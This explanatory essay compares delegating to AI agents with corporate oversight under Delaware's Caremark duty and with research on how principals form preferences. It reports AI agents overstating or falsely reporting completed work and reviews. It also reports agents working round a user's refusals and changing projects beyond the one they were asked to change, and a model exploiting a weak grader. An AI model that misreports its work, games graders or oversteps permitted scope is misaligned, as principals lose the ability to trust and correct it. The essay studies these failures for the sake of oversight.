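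Finally, even an honest report may make little difference if the principal has no time to read it. A developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) described having three hours to deliver some code, reading none of what the agent wrote, and shipping it because it worked when tested.

All five conditions have to hold, so reporting is unreliable overall even if each condition is fairly reliable. If each holds nine times in ten when the earlier ones have held, the principal can respond to only 59% of departures. If every subordinate were always willing to report, this would rise to only 66%.

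### How often AI agents ask

AI agents do stop to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied the use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and used Anthropic's own model to classify the sessions. In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its questions also increased faster with task complexity than users' interruptions did. Claude Code most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

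Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). In those cases the agent had carried on and a person had to step in, though the count does not show whether the agent should have known to ask. Users with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving its actions in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users.

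Anthropic thinks people move from approving each step to watching and intervening, which would be close to Bass's active management by exception. The company acknowledges that experienced users may simply take on harder tasks. A more serious limitation is that the study counted the questions Claude Code asked but not those it should have asked. Claude Code may also have stopped at the wrong moments.

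To count the questions an agent fails to ask, researchers need tasks where they know beforehand what it has to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) has 300 such tasks, made from existing programming and database problems by removing or obscuring three to five essential pieces of information in each. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of quick. Agents could question a simulated human, a language model that supplied a missing detail only when the agent asked specifically about it.

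Given all the information and three attempts, four leading models from early 2026 each solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks. When they had to work out what to ask, they solved between 5% and 39%. The best model asked questions about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and none asked about more than 36% of the gaps in the programming tasks.

Most of the gaps became apparent only after work had begun. One model found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it had access to the databases, but only 11% when it had just the written tasks. A principal therefore cannot expect an agent to raise every ambiguity before it starts.

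These tasks are less forgiving than ordinary work because the designers kept only gaps that an agent could not get past by guessing. But the simulated human was unusually patient and always available. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of task, so later models may well do better.

Permission requests can fail as warnings too. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. After one interviewee refused several requests from an agent, it stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace but asked it to change only one project. The agent changed others as well, which its access already allowed. The study relies on what volunteers remembered,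 so it shows that these things happen but not how often.

### When agents report finished work

An agent's final report may not make up for its asking too little, because the report can be wrong. Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports by coding agents with the records of their work and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Another announced "All clean" because a checking program had printed that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. That message showed that the check had run, but not whether it had found errors. The reports came from sessions that developers had agreed to share publicly, and some claims were impossible to check, so 37% is not an estimate for coding agents in general.

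In a more controlled test, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files and say how they had scoped the review. It counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else, but agents still missed at least one file entirely in 68% of 1,140 runs. Agents disclosed the gap in only 20% of these incomplete reviews. They claimed a complete review in 53% and did not mention that anything was missing in the rest. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58% of the planted defects, compared with 32% for agents that had covered every file.

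There were only five kinds of review, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They did not try to establish whether an agent meant to mislead, so their figures do not show whether agents failed to recognise the gap or were unwilling to report it. The difference matters to a principal because rewarding honesty helps only when an agent is unwilling to report.

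Delegation did not solve the problem. Smyth and colleagues required some of the agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents, which increased the number of files covered. But in 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, the gap still went undisclosed.

Agents' reports of failure appear to be more trustworthy than their reports of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a principal can usually believe an agent that reports a problem and should be more careful with one that reports success. This is a difficulty for management by exception, which depends on treating the absence of bad news as evidence that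 all is well.

### Rewarding an agent for admitting violations

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output after its main answer. This "confession" lists the instructions and objectives the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the main answer.

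In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, four OpenAI researchers compare a model reporting its own misbehavior to a person using an anonymous tip line, except that the model also keeps whatever it gained by misbehaving. Few employers could offer the same terms. Wells Fargo, for example, would have had to let bankers who admitted opening fake accounts keep their jobs and bonuses.

In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As worded, this is a share of all cases, not of violations. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of cases, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader. The model learned to exploit the grader's mistakes in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

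The work was a small proof of concept on one model, and confessions do not prevent violations. Still, it suggests that an agent's ordinary report may leave out things the agent could disclose if asked separately. OpenAI also tried rewarding models for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but this seems not to have been enough for long file reviews. Smyth and colleagues found that three later OpenAI models gave misleading reports in 94% of their incomplete runs.

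### The honest subordinate who has misunderstood

Almost all the violations that the model failed to confess came from genuine confusion, which more honesty would not have fixed. Either the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake.

Suppose the research group leader's AI agent refuses 40 meetings in a month, and she would object to 12 of the refusals, all to students. The agent interprets its job as protecting her time. It reports two of the 12 because it cannot tell whether the students have a deadline. She corrects both promptly, and now has some evidence that the agent tells her when it is unsure. It doesn't report the other ten because they fit its interpretation of the job, so by its own standard it has reported every exception.

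This is the hardest case for management by exception because the usual remedies do not fix it. A more diligent agent would check its refusals more carefully, but still against the wrong standard. Protecting the agent from punishment would not help, since it has nothing to hide. Even if the principal answered every report within a minute, the agent would still not report the ten students.

Somebody has to compare the agent's work with what the principal actually wants. She can do this by looking at some refusals, or a student's complaint may prompt her to. The agent could also state how it understands the job, much as Sherman sent Grant his plan. The list of objectives in an OpenAI confession might serve this purpose. If the group leader read the list and found nothing about students, she might notice the omission, but she might also miss it, since she left students out of her own instructions.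 Reading the list would take far less time than reading the agent's messages, but she would be examining how the agent makes decisions instead of waiting for exceptions.

### Where to set the threshold

When an agent has doubts, it needs a threshold for asking. Suppose a question takes five minutes of the principal's time and always gets the right answer, while a wrong decision takes an hour to fix. The agent should ask whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds 5/60, or about 8%. If the decision could destroy a month's work, it should ask at a much lower level of doubt.

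The calculation needs a good estimate of that chance. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) derives a threshold for when a weaker model should hand its task to a stronger one. In simulations, the method failed when the weaker model's confidence poorly predicted whether it would succeed. An agent that is confident in a misreading will not ask for help, even with quite a low threshold.

A low threshold can also leave the principal with more questions than she can answer. Suppose that agents make 1,000 decisions a day, 20 of them wrong, and that she has time to examine 60:

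| Threshold | Decisions escalated | Mistakes among them | Mistakes she finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 18 | about 4 |
| Medium | 60 | 12 | 12 |
| High | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With the low threshold, the agents send her nearly all the mistakes, but she finds fewer than with the high one because she reaches only a fifth of the questions. If the agents ranked their questions by how unsure they were of the answers, she could read the top 60 and find 12 mistakes. That would also depend on how well their doubts matched their mistakes. The table assumes that she examines each case properly, but people who face many requests often stop doing so.

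Trinh and colleagues' scoring penalises agents for asking too many questions or too few. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of questions that are relevant and the share of gaps that the agent asks about, so it is low if either share is low. An agent that needs 50 questions to uncover four of five gaps scores 14.5%. If it uncovered the same four with five questions, it would score 80%. This is a reasonable way to compare agents, but a principal would want a different balance for deleting records than for booking a meeting room.

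When several agents share one principal, each question also delays the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this problem and shows that an agent with more work to do while it waits may ask sooner, which increases the demand on the person. The paper mentions that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust its customer-service agents' escalation thresholds when staffing is tight. Raising the thresholds keeps the queue manageable, but fewer problems then reach a person even though customers have just as many.

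A high threshold is particularly likely to miss slow drift, because no single step is large enough to report. Comparing results with recent ones, as Taylor's past averages allow, can hide the drift completely. Suppose a team's output falls by 1% a week, and its manager hears only about weeks that are more than 5% worse than the one before. After a year, output has fallen by 41% and she has heard nothing. If she had compared each week with a fixed standard set at the start, she would have heard in the sixth week. But fixed standards go out of date as the work changes, and if she resets hers to current output without finding out why it fell, she accepts all the drift so far as normal.

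## What company boards must know: the Caremark duty

Company directors depend heavily on managers to tell them when something is wrong. If nobody tells them and the company is harmed, a shareholder may sue the directors on the company's behalf for not knowing. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts have had to decide how much directors must find out about decisions they never see, and since 1963 the courts have come to expect more.

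### Price-fixing at Allis-Chalmers

Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment and had more than 31,000 employees, 24 plants and 145 sales offices. Its policy was to leave each decision to the lowest level of management that could handle it, so department managers usually set prices. The 14 directors met almost every month for several hours, received financial and operating figures, and reviewed profit goals once a year. From 1956, some employees conspired with other manufacturers to fix prices and rig bids. The directors got their first hint in the summer of 1959, from newspaper stories about identical bids. The director responsible for that side of the business looked into it and found nothing. The company's lawyers found reason for suspicion only after a grand jury had summoned some of the employees.

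Two shareholders argued that the directors should have had a system for catching such conduct. The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co*, Justice Wolcott (1963) wrote that until something makes directors suspicious, they may rely on their subordinates' honesty and have no duty to run a "corporate system of espionage". They would be liable if they ignored obvious danger signs.

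Wolcott treated the company's size as a reason to expect less of its directors, since they could not know all their employees and had to stick to broad policy. Critics of delegating decisions without seeing them start from the same fact and conclude that such directors are not in control. His rule also has a gap, because directors must act on suspicion but will not become suspicious unless the right information reaches them. Price-fixing tends to raise profits, so it would have made the figures these directors reviewed look better.

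### Caremark and the duty to be informed

*In re Caremark Intern, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996) closed part of this gap. William Allen was the chancellor of Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes. Caremark was a health care company with about 7,000 employees and 90 branches. Federal law barred it from paying doctors for referring patients whose treatment the government paid for. It could lawfully pay doctors for advice and research, but some of the doctors it paid also sent it patients. Prosecutors alleged it had paid a Minneapolis doctor more than $1.1 million to distribute a growth hormone, and that he had done almost none of the consulting described in his 1991 contract. The company pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid about $250 million in fines and settlements.

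The directors knew that the company had consulting contracts with doctors, and their advisers had told them that the contracts were lawful but open to challenge. Somebody would have had to check a doctor's work to discover that he was doing no consulting.

Allen thought directors had to try, in good faith, to make sure the company had a reporting system they considered adequate to bring them the right information in time. They did not have to check the company's conduct themselves, but they could not wait for grounds for suspicion, because a board cannot supervise a company without timely information. He also pointed to federal sentencing guidelines from 1991, which gave companies strong reasons to detect and report their own crimes. Directors could judge how much detail the system should provide. He wrote that no system would catch everything, and that a duty to know every part of the business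 in detail would be incompatible with running a large company.

Allen thought directors should judge whether the reporting system is adequate, but he would hold them liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as not trying to have a system at all. He thought this lenient test probably benefited shareholders, because qualified people would be more willing to serve as directors. Caremark's own directors were unlikely to be found liable. The company had internal audits, an ethics manual and a confidential hotline, and an outside auditor had found no material weakness in its controls.

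Allen was deciding only whether to approve a settlement, so he did not need to rule on whether anyone had breached the duty. It became settled law ten years later through *Stone v. Ritter*, a case about the bank AmSouth. The bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees had not complied with the Bank Secrecy Act, under which banks must report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court held that Allen had stated the necessary conditions for holding directors liable for poor oversight. Morris James' *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a law firm's note on the decision, sets out two routes to liability:

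1. The directors completely failed to put any reporting system or controls in place.
2. They had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning of problems that needed their attention.

Both routes require bad faith. Compliance Week explains that the directors must have known they were not doing their duty, which the law firm Potter Anderson notes is worse than gross negligence. The court therefore treated a failure of oversight as disloyalty to the company. A Delaware company cannot exempt its directors from paying damages for disloyalty, though it can for carelessness.

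AmSouth's directors had approved policies, made particular departments responsible for filing the reports, and received regular updates. The court dismissed the case, explaining that when there have been no warning signs, judges should look at what directors did to set up a reasonable system, without "second-guessing" them because employees later did harm (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2006).

### Listeria at Blue Bell

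For years, courts rarely let a case go ahead against a board for doing too little. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019) allowed one against the board of Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made little except ice cream. Leo Strine, then Delaware's chief justice, took the facts from a shareholder's complaint and the documents it drew on. There had been no trial, so he had to draw every reasonable inference in the shareholder's favour.

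From 2009, federal and state inspectors kept finding problems at Blue Bell's three plants, including condensation dripping into cartons and a spider's web near the ingredients. The company then had five positive tests for listeria, a bacterium that can kill people, in 2013 and ten in 2014. Paul Kruse, the chief executive, and Greg Bridges, the head of operations, were responsible for the plants. The minutes show how little of this reached the board:

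| Board meeting | What management had been told | What the minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Two positive listeria reports from the Oklahoma plant that month | Nothing about listeria |
| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three results far above the legal limit for coliform bacteria, a sign of poor hygiene | A brief discussion of two plants, and "a good report" from a Texas environmental agency |
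| September 2014 | Repeated positive tests during the year | A sanitation audit "went well" |
| 19 February 2015 | Texas health officials had found listeria in Blue Bell samples | Nothing about listeria |
| 25 February 2015 | The company had begun a limited recall | The first mention of the problem |

Even then, the directors left the response to management. A month later, they passed a resolution supporting Kruse and his staff. On 20 April, the company recalled everything it made. Eight people had fallen ill in Kansas and Texas, and three of them died. Blue Bell laid off more than a third of its workforce.

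The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against the directors. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, a laboratory that tested for contamination, outside audits and regular government inspections, and its managers often talked to the board about operations. The court thought that the shareholder was really complaining that the monitoring had worked badly, and that the Caremark duty does not cover such a complaint.

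The Supreme Court reversed this decision. Strine answered that all this monitoring informed the managers. Food regulations required the company to control hazards in its plants but did not generally require anyone to tell the directors what the inspectors and laboratories had found. The board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule about which reports managers must pass on. Managers at almost any company will mention operations at a board meeting, so the duty would be a "chimera" if that were enough to satisfy it. Strine held that directors must try to set up a reasonable system for monitoring the company's central compliance risks, and that for an ice-cream maker food safety was "essential and mission critical".

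Blue Bell's board practised passive management by exception. It received only favourable reports about sanitation. These could mislead the other directors even if the managers never lied, since the September audit may well have been as good as Bridges told them.

If the directors had asked for a quarterly count of positive listeria tests, they could have seen the problem growing a year before the recall, without visiting a plant or reviewing anyone's decisions. But managers who had to report that count would have had a reason to test less. After the recall, federal inspectors found that two of the three plants had not done all the microbial testing they should have. The directors would therefore also have needed to know how many tests the plants were doing, and preferably to get the results directly from the laboratory.

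### Aircraft safety, and the duty of officers

In 2021 the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two 737 MAX crashes. It treated aircraft safety as mission critical for an aircraft manufacturer. Boeing is much larger than Blue Bell and sells many more products, so neither a company's size nor its range of products excuses the board from monitoring the most obvious danger. In *Graham*, by contrast, the company's size helped the directors.

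Two years later, in a case about McDonald's, the same court held that a company's officers, the senior managers who run it, also owe a duty of oversight. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2024 Caremark Developments*, officers are mainly responsible for reporting warning signs in their own part of the business, but may also have to report especially egregious ones elsewhere. The officers' duty helps a board because most of what it hears comes through officers, and the reporting channel that directors must have achieves less if the head of operations has no duty to use it.

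### A channel and a response

Directors can therefore meet Delaware's standard while seeing almost none of the company's decisions. They must make an honest attempt to have a system for reporting serious problems to them, and they must not knowingly ignore those reports. For central risks, the system must work without depending on managers choosing to report. Beer's alarm had the same purpose. The standard counts against the strongest form of the view that oversight requires seeing decisions, but it also rules out a board setting goals and limits and then waiting to hear from management.

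But the standard is about effort, so a board can meet it without learning anything useful. Strine listed several cases that had failed because the directors had some system in place. Citigroup had procedures for monitoring risk and lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages. General Motors had a system for reporting risks to its board, and customers still died. In another case, managers had deliberately hidden the backdating of stock options from the board's audit committee. Similarly, Wells Fargo's directors asked how many people the bank had dismissed and got the wrong number.

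It may be right not to make such directors pay, since they tried to find out, but trying does not show that they were in control. By premise 5, a director's right to correct her managers exists in name only if they hide things from her, however honestly she tried to find out. A dismissed lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that a board's oversight worked.

The idea of mission-critical risk also works best for dangers that anyone could name in advance. Anyone can know, without seeing any of an ice-cream company's decisions, that its products could poison people. But a board may have blind spots like the research group leader's about her students, and the duty does little to help it find them.

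### Whether the duty changes anything

One objection is that directors face little risk of liability. Allen called a Caremark claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win on, and later judges have often repeated the phrase. Bad faith is hard to prove, especially from outside the company. The shareholder must also normally ask the board to bring the lawsuit itself, unless there is reason to doubt that a majority of directors could consider the request impartially.

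In the Blue Bell case, this second hurdle nearly ended the separate claim against Kruse and Bridges. The shareholder had to cast doubt on directors holding eight of the board's 15 votes, and the Court of Chancery counted only seven. The Supreme Court added the vote of W.J. Rankin, a retired finance chief who had started as an assistant to Kruse's father. The Kruse family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after Rankin. This question of independence was separate from how well anyone had monitored the safety of the ice cream.

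Another objection is that the duty produces paperwork. A board has good reason to concentrate on committees, schedules and minutes, because courts can see these much more easily than what directors understood. In a 2020 article also called *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the lawyers Zeberkiewicz and Greco described the decision as guidance on systems that "demonstrate compliance" with the duty. Their firm had represented Kruse and Bridges. A board could follow such guidance by putting food safety on its agenda every quarter and accepting a two-line report that the latest audit went well.

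Regular reports do, however, expose directors to liability by the second route. Once their papers include a report of repeated positive tests, directors will find it harder to claim that they did not know, and a court may ask why they did nothing. In *Clovis*, decided a few months after *Marchand*, shareholders of a drug company got past the first stage by alleging that its directors had ignored warnings about how managers were reporting the results of a clinical trial. Morris James cites both cases as examples of what such a claim needs to survive. The threat of liability may not always improve what directors learn, because a director who worries about ignoring bad news could either read the reports more carefully or prefer a system that seldom delivers bad news.

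Defenders of the duty reply that a claim can matter long before anyone proves it. Delaware shareholders can demand to inspect certain company records before they sue. The Blue Bell shareholder did this, and the board's minutes became his best evidence because they did not mention listeria. If a claim survives the first motion to dismiss, the shareholder can demand more documents and question witnesses, which gives the directors a strong reason to settle. *Marchand* was a ruling at this early stage and did not decide whether Blue Bell's directors were liable. The Harvard forum reported in its review of 2024 that courts had become more receptive to these claims over the previous few years.

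This reply is convincing about the risk of being sued but less so about whether boards learn more, because the cases reach court after a disaster and do not show how many disasters better-informed boards have prevented. Delaware also narrowed shareholders' right to inspect records in March 2025, when it amended its company law to limit most inspections to formal documents, such as minutes and the papers directors received. A shareholder could still discover that a board had never discussed listeria, but would find it harder to get the emails showing that a director had heard about it and done nothing.

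## Whether principals learn what they want by seeing decisions

Blue Bell's directors could know that they wanted to prevent food poisoning without seeing a case of it. The research group leader, by contrast, had written nothing about students and objected only after she saw whom her AI agent had refused. If principals often learn what they want by seeing decisions, even a careful statement of intent written beforehand will be incomplete.

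Her objection has three possible explanations. She may have always wanted students to come first but never put this into words. She may have had no view until she saw a case, because she had never had to weigh a student's problem against a journalist's deadline. Or she may have been content for the agent to protect her time until a week of refusals made her want something else.

These explanations affect premise 2, which concerns drift from unstated intent. If she had an aim but hadn't stated it, an assistant who had worked for her for years might have known it and acted on it. If she hadn't yet decided what she wanted, no assistant could have known, and the agent in effect decided for her. If her aim changed, an agent that had faithfully followed the old one drifted only once she changed her mind.

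### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known argument that aims can be unsettled. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he held that people who make general rules are handicapped by ignorance of fact, since they cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, and by what he called indeterminacy of aim. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It comes from a chapter in which he argued that legal rules typically have a core of plain meaning, as Bix (1991) explains.

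A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars and buses, and the lawmakers who passed it decided that peace in the park was worth keeping those out. Then a child brings an electric toy car. The lawmakers had not thought of toy cars, so they had never decided whether to give up a little peace for the children's pleasure. Whatever they decide now will make their aim more definite than it was when they wrote the rule.

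Hart's critic Lon Fuller imagined a different case, in which local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck in the park as a memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, describes Fuller as insisting that the language of a rule can never determine a legal outcome by itself. A statement of purpose handles Fuller's case quite well, because a park keeper who knows that the rule is there to protect peace and quiet can see that a truck on a pedestal does no harm. But he cannot decide whether to allow the toy car, because he knows that the lawmakers want quiet but not how much of it they would give up.

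This limit applies to mission command as well as to rules. General Collins could move the meeting place from Paderborn because closing the ring was all that mattered. If he had needed to weigh closing the ring against another aim, and Eisenhower had never compared the two, the stated purpose would not have helped him decide.

Hart's argument shows that unsettled cases are possible, but not how many will arise or how much they will matter. Rule-makers can also imagine cases like the toy car beforehand, as Hart did, and settle them in advance.

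### Choosing values and policies together

Public officials face the same difficulty when they compare policies. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an administrator making policy on inflation, who could rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then compare every possible policy against the list. Lindblom thought no one could do this. Administrators instead take one main objective, such as level prices, consider a few other goals that complicate it, and compare a small number of policies. A University of Utah summary of the article, *"Muddling Through"?*, describes choosing goals and analysing policies under this method as "closely intertwined".

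Suppose one policy would bring 2% inflation and 6% unemployment, and another would bring 3% inflation and 5% unemployment. The administrator only has to decide whether one point less unemployment is worth one point more inflation, and in deciding this he chooses a policy and a balance of values at once. He might answer differently if unemployment were 12%, so no general ranking of stable prices and employment could have given him the answer in advance.

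If Lindblom is right, a principal who delegates the choice of policy also delegates part of the choice of values. Congress gave the Federal Communications Commission several principles for subsidising telephone services, and the Commission decided how much weight to give each one whenever it approved a programme. If Congress looked at none of these programmes, it would not know what balance of values it was pursuing.

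But Lindblom's administrator compares policies before anyone carries them out. So his argument is a good reason to show principals concrete options, but a weaker reason for them to watch what their agents do afterwards.

### Two answers about the same bet

Hart and Lindblom reasoned from examples, but psychologists have tested whether people have settled preferences to report. One of the best experiments, described in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972), was a game that a professional dealer ran in a Las Vegas casino for ten weeks. Forty-four people completed it, some more than once, for 53 games in total. They played with their own money, in chips worth between 5 and 25 cents. Seven of them worked as dealers in Las Vegas.

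In the first part, players chose between pairs of bets. One pair offered a small bet and a large bet. The small bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The large bet had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average. Each player faced ten favourable pairs like this one and ten unfavourable pairs with the wins and losses swapped.

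In the second part, players saw the same bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one, or the most they would pay to get rid of it. A roulette spin then set the dealer's offer. If the offer was at least as good for the player as his named price, the sale went ahead at the offered price; otherwise he played the bet. Overstating a price could make a player miss a good offer, and understating it could make him sell for too little, so he did best to name his true price.

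For instance, a player who asked for 9 chips received 11 if the dealer's offer came out at 11, but had to play the bet if it came out at 7.

| What the player chose | Times | Later valued the rejected bet more highly |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable pair, small bet | 229 | 185 (81%) |
| Favourable pair, large bet | 255 | 25 (10%) |
| Unfavourable pair, small bet | 236 | 46 (20%) |
| Unfavourable pair, large bet | 112 | 85 (76%) |

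Carelessness would not explain why most of the reversals ran in one direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people who set a price start from the largest amount they could win or lose and adjust it too little, whereas people who choose between two bets give more weight to the odds. They left out 182 of the 530 unfavourable pairs, mostly because players had treated one bet as good and the other as bad, so the results for favourable bets are firmer. One student they interviewed had chosen one bet over another three times and bid more for the other every time, but said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices.

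*The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes the view that people often construct preferences when asked about them, rather than reporting ones they already hold. This supports the idea that principals' aims are unsettled, but it also casts doubt on whether seeing cases will settle them. A director might prefer the more cautious of two projects when she sees them side by side, but give the bolder one a larger budget when she considers each alone. If she only sees projects one way, she may mistake an effect of the format for her own aim.

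However, the bets in each pair had the same average value, so the experiment is mainly about choices between options of similar value. It gives little reason to think that rephrasing the question would make the group leader want her manuscripts leaked.

### Criteria that change during grading

Early evidence with AI outputs comes from *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), a study of nine software practitioners who used a tool called EvalGen. A language model picked out named entities, such as people and companies, from 100 tweets, and the practitioners wrote criteria for its outputs and graded outputs as good or bad. They needed criteria to grade but worked out their criteria by grading, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria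 they already had.

Some of these aims seem to have been unspoken. Everyone had a criterion against hashtags, but one participant wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" and another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Other aims changed. Two participants at first failed any output that included anything other than proper nouns. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. They may have learned that their standard was needlessly strict, or they may have lowered it to what the model could manage.

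The sessions lasted at most 75 minutes, and the researchers supplied the task. People grading someone else's tweets probably have fewer settled aims than a principal reading her own correspondence. Shankar and colleagues did not test whether more time would have settled the participants' criteria, but they doubt it, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) went on to ask five dietitians and five mathematics teachers to write criteria for answers in their own fields, first from the request alone and then after reading three models' answers. Ten people who had used services in those fields did the same. The experts could specify a great deal before reading any answers. One dietitian wanted cereals with less than 20% of the daily value of added sugar and at least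 10% of the daily value of fibre and of protein. But reading the answers led to further criteria. When one answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered unsuitable, she added a criterion excluding them.

But many of the later criteria copied features of the answers. After reading an answer that began with a verdict on the product, one dietitian wanted a verdict "right away". Dietitians wrote no criteria about whether answers were understandable before they read any answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is criteria drift or overfitting, which means fitting one's standards too closely to the few examples at hand. Their study cannot fully separate the two. It also had no group that got another 15 minutes to think without reading answers, so some criteria might have been added just from having more time.

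*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, supports a modest version of the finding. Teaching experts made their criteria more descriptive as they compared a chatbot's answers with an automated judge's scores. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) is more discouraging. Its evaluators relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references, and their judgements drifted and diverged across rounds. A person who changes her criteria while grading may therefore be learning what she wants or just being inconsistent. One test is whether she still uses the new criterion on different cases a month later.

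### What people say they want and what they reward

A much larger study, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), compares people's general priorities with their reactions to specific answers. It uses PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. Features not in the survey, including length, formatting and the language of refusals, were at least as closely associated with the ratings of the answers as textual measures of the seven qualities were.

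People who said they cared more about a quality tended to prefer answers from models that other participants saw as strong in it. But these stated priorities were a poor guide to the concrete features people rewarded. Their comments on actual conversations were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers rewarded length less, even when they had made the request in an earlier conversation. This would be expected if seeing specific cases helps people express unspoken aims.

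Knowing more about a person improved predictions of her next choice by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of what people in general prefer. Most participants had only about six conversations, which is not much to learn someone's tastes from.

### When agents' decisions change the aim

Agents' decisions sometimes change what the principal is trying to do before she notices. The management scholar Robert Burgelman studied how Intel, which began as a memory-chip company, left that business in the mid-1980s. Its production planners divided factory capacity among products by a rule that favoured whichever earned the most from it. As competition pushed down the price of memory chips, planners following the rule shifted more and more capacity to microprocessors. No planner had decided that Intel should become a microprocessor company, but these allocations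 had largely made it one while its leaders still thought of it as a memory company.

Governing by a fixed rule worked rather well here. The planners' decisions probably served Intel better than its leaders' idea of the company would have. But the leaders' other decisions, such as what research to pay for, still followed the old idea, and they could have reconsidered it sooner if they had looked at where the capacity was going. The case is also famous because the change succeeded. The same kind of rule could take a company out of a business that was about to recover.

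An agent that chooses which cases its principal sees influences the principal more directly. If the group leader's AI agent showed her 20 refusals, all to salesmen, she might conclude that she wanted it to refuse more people. This could happen without the agent intending it, for example if it picked the refusals it was most confident about.

Experience with AI can shift preferences too. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), nearly 1,000 people talked to an AI over 28 days. The share who would rather discuss personal matters with an AI than with a person rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The change was mostly among people assigned personal or open-ended conversations, so the conversations probably caused it. The figures do not show whether these people discovered that an AI suited them or just got used to it.

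A favourable reaction to a case is also not always a good guide to what someone would want on reflection. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on PRISM participants' ratings. The participants preferred the resulting models, which were also more sycophantic, more verbose and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Kirk and colleagues worry that people reward these traits in a short test even though the traits could do harm over a longer period.

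A principal can partly protect herself by writing down what she wants before she looks at any decisions, and by choosing the cases herself or at random. She would then at least notice when her standards had changed, and could ask why. Szymanski and colleagues similarly recommend that experts set detailed criteria before they review outputs.

### Stable aims and invented cases

People can know some of their aims without seeing decisions. Kirk and colleagues went back to 530 PRISM participants about 22 months after the original study, and 488 stood by what they had written about how they wanted AI to behave. This is good evidence that broad aims can last. It is compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings, because someone can want "helpful" answers for years without deciding how long a helpful answer should be.

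Principals may also learn as much from invented cases as from real ones. The evidence for criteria drift comes from such cases. Shankar and colleagues' participants graded outputs for a practice task, and Szymanski and colleagues wrote the requests themselves. In Las Vegas, people playing for money behaved much like the students who had played for imaginary or small stakes in earlier experiments. So the argument from unsettled aims supports looking at concrete cases, but gives no special reason for those cases to be real decisions.

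Invented cases contain only what somebody thought to include. A test message from one student would not have shown the group leader how refusals to students would add up over a week. Invented cases also don't show her what her agents are doing. If she decides from one that students come first, she still has to look at some real refusals, or hear from the students, to learn whether the agent puts them first.

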